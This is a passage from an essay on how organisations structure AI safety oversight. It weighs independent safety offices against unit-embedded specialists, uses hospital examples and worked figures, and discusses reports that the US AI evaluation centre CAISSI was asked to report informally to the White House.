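An independent office can give any manager the same bad news, because no manager sets its staff's pay. It can also compare problems across units. If three hospitals in a group each find a few letters with the wrong dose of the same drug, each may attribute them to chance, while a central office could recognise a fault in the tool.

Because an independent office is removed from the work, its staff learn about it from documents and scheduled visits, and managers choose much of what they see. The staff can lose touch with how a ward or a test track works, and then make demands that are hard to meet and do little for safety.

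Managers may also stop feeling responsible for safety. Suppose the head of medicine's own staff catch 60% of dangerous changes to the discharge tool. The hospital group then sets up an independent office that catches 60% of those that reach it.

| What the head of medicine's staff do | Dangerous changes they catch | Dangerous changes that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Check as carefully as before | 60% | 16% |
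| Relax because the office will check | 20% | 32% |
| Stop checking | None | 40% |

In the last row, the group pays for an office but is no safer than before. Pernell and colleagues suspected something similar at banks that appointed chief risk officers. Britain's system of duty holders is one answer to this problem, because the commander remains responsible for an aircraft even after it passes the regulator's audit.

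The harder question is how independent the office should be. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the US Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models, became an example in November 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

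The argument for closeness to the White House is that the centre is weak and needs powerful support. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April it hired a director who left within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Contact with the president's staff could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. A test result that reaches the White House quickly is also more likely to affect what the government does.

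Critics answer that the White House could politicise judgments about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, worries more broadly that the administration treats the safety of AI models as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. AI companies also hire their own evaluators, but they can limit those evaluators' access or dismiss them. If the government's testers lose their independence, there may be no independent evaluators left whom the companies cannot dismiss.

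The centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when Congress began asking why. In November the Associated Press described the White House request as recent, so the new reporting line may have had nothing to do with the centre's decision to stop publishing. Even so, the centre's formal independence had not kept its findings public.

The worst feature of the arrangement is probably its informality. A written reporting line would set out what the White House may ask for and make it easier to find out later whether anyone had asked for a change to a report. The European rules for data protection officers also show that an office can be close to leadership without being controlled by it. The White House could receive CAISSI's results early, under a rule that the centre publishes them unchanged within 30 days.

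### Mixed designs

Most organisations combine these arrangements. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, half of a panel of 12 experts agreed that a company should manage responsible AI centrally, but when they explained their answers, 11 of the 12 wanted both a central team and responsibility in the business units. The panel was small, and it is easy to favour both before having to decide who controls what.

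| Design | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists work in a unit, but a central office controls their careers | Daily contact with the work, and some protection from the unit's manager | The manager's control over part of his team, and a boss who sees the specialist at work |
| A commander is answerable, and a separate regulator audits him | One person who cannot pass on the blame, and an outside check | Speed, and the regulator's presence when the commander makes a decision |
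| Safety, product and the chief executive decide together | A quick decision by people who can carry it out | Individual responsibility, and a safety chief free to criticise the decision afterwards |
| A central office sets standards, and volunteers promote them in each unit | Wide coverage at little cost | Time and independence, because the volunteers have other jobs and ordinary bosses |

Putting specialists in a unit under a central office is close to what Hopkins proposed for refineries, and American military lawyers work similarly. At the hospital, the group's safety chief would appraise and promote the safety officer.

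But the safety chief would know little about the officer's work. If he supervises ten officers and does nothing else in a 40-hour week, he has four hours for each. He will be tempted to ask the head of medicine how the officer is doing, and the head of medicine would then regain some of the influence that the design was meant to remove. Boeing's engineers had a similar problem with pay and rankings. The chief could instead recheck a sample of the officer's decisions, though that takes time too.

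The arrangement also has drawbacks for the head of medicine, who has to work with an officer he did not choose and cannot move to other duties when the wards are short of staff. If she is slow or wrong, he must complain to another department. Doctors may see her as head office's informer and stop telling her about small problems, just as the foremen in Dalton's factories had reason not to tell visiting engineers about theirs. A long posting to the same hospital might win the doctors' trust, but she may come to think more like them the longer she stays.

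A central office also has to decide which uses of AI to cover. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a team covering every use becomes a bottleneck, while one covering only recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere. It also warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, who strongly disagreed with centralising, argued that putting every project through the same checks works badly for complex ones and leaves out people who should be involved.

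Suppose the hospital group has 100 AI tools and five central reviewers, and each review takes one person two weeks. In a 46-week working year, the reviewers can complete 115 reviews, enough to look at every tool once. If suppliers update every tool monthly, there will be 1,200 updates a year. The hospitals would have to approve most of them, and the central office would depend on each hospital to recognise the updates that could hurt someone.
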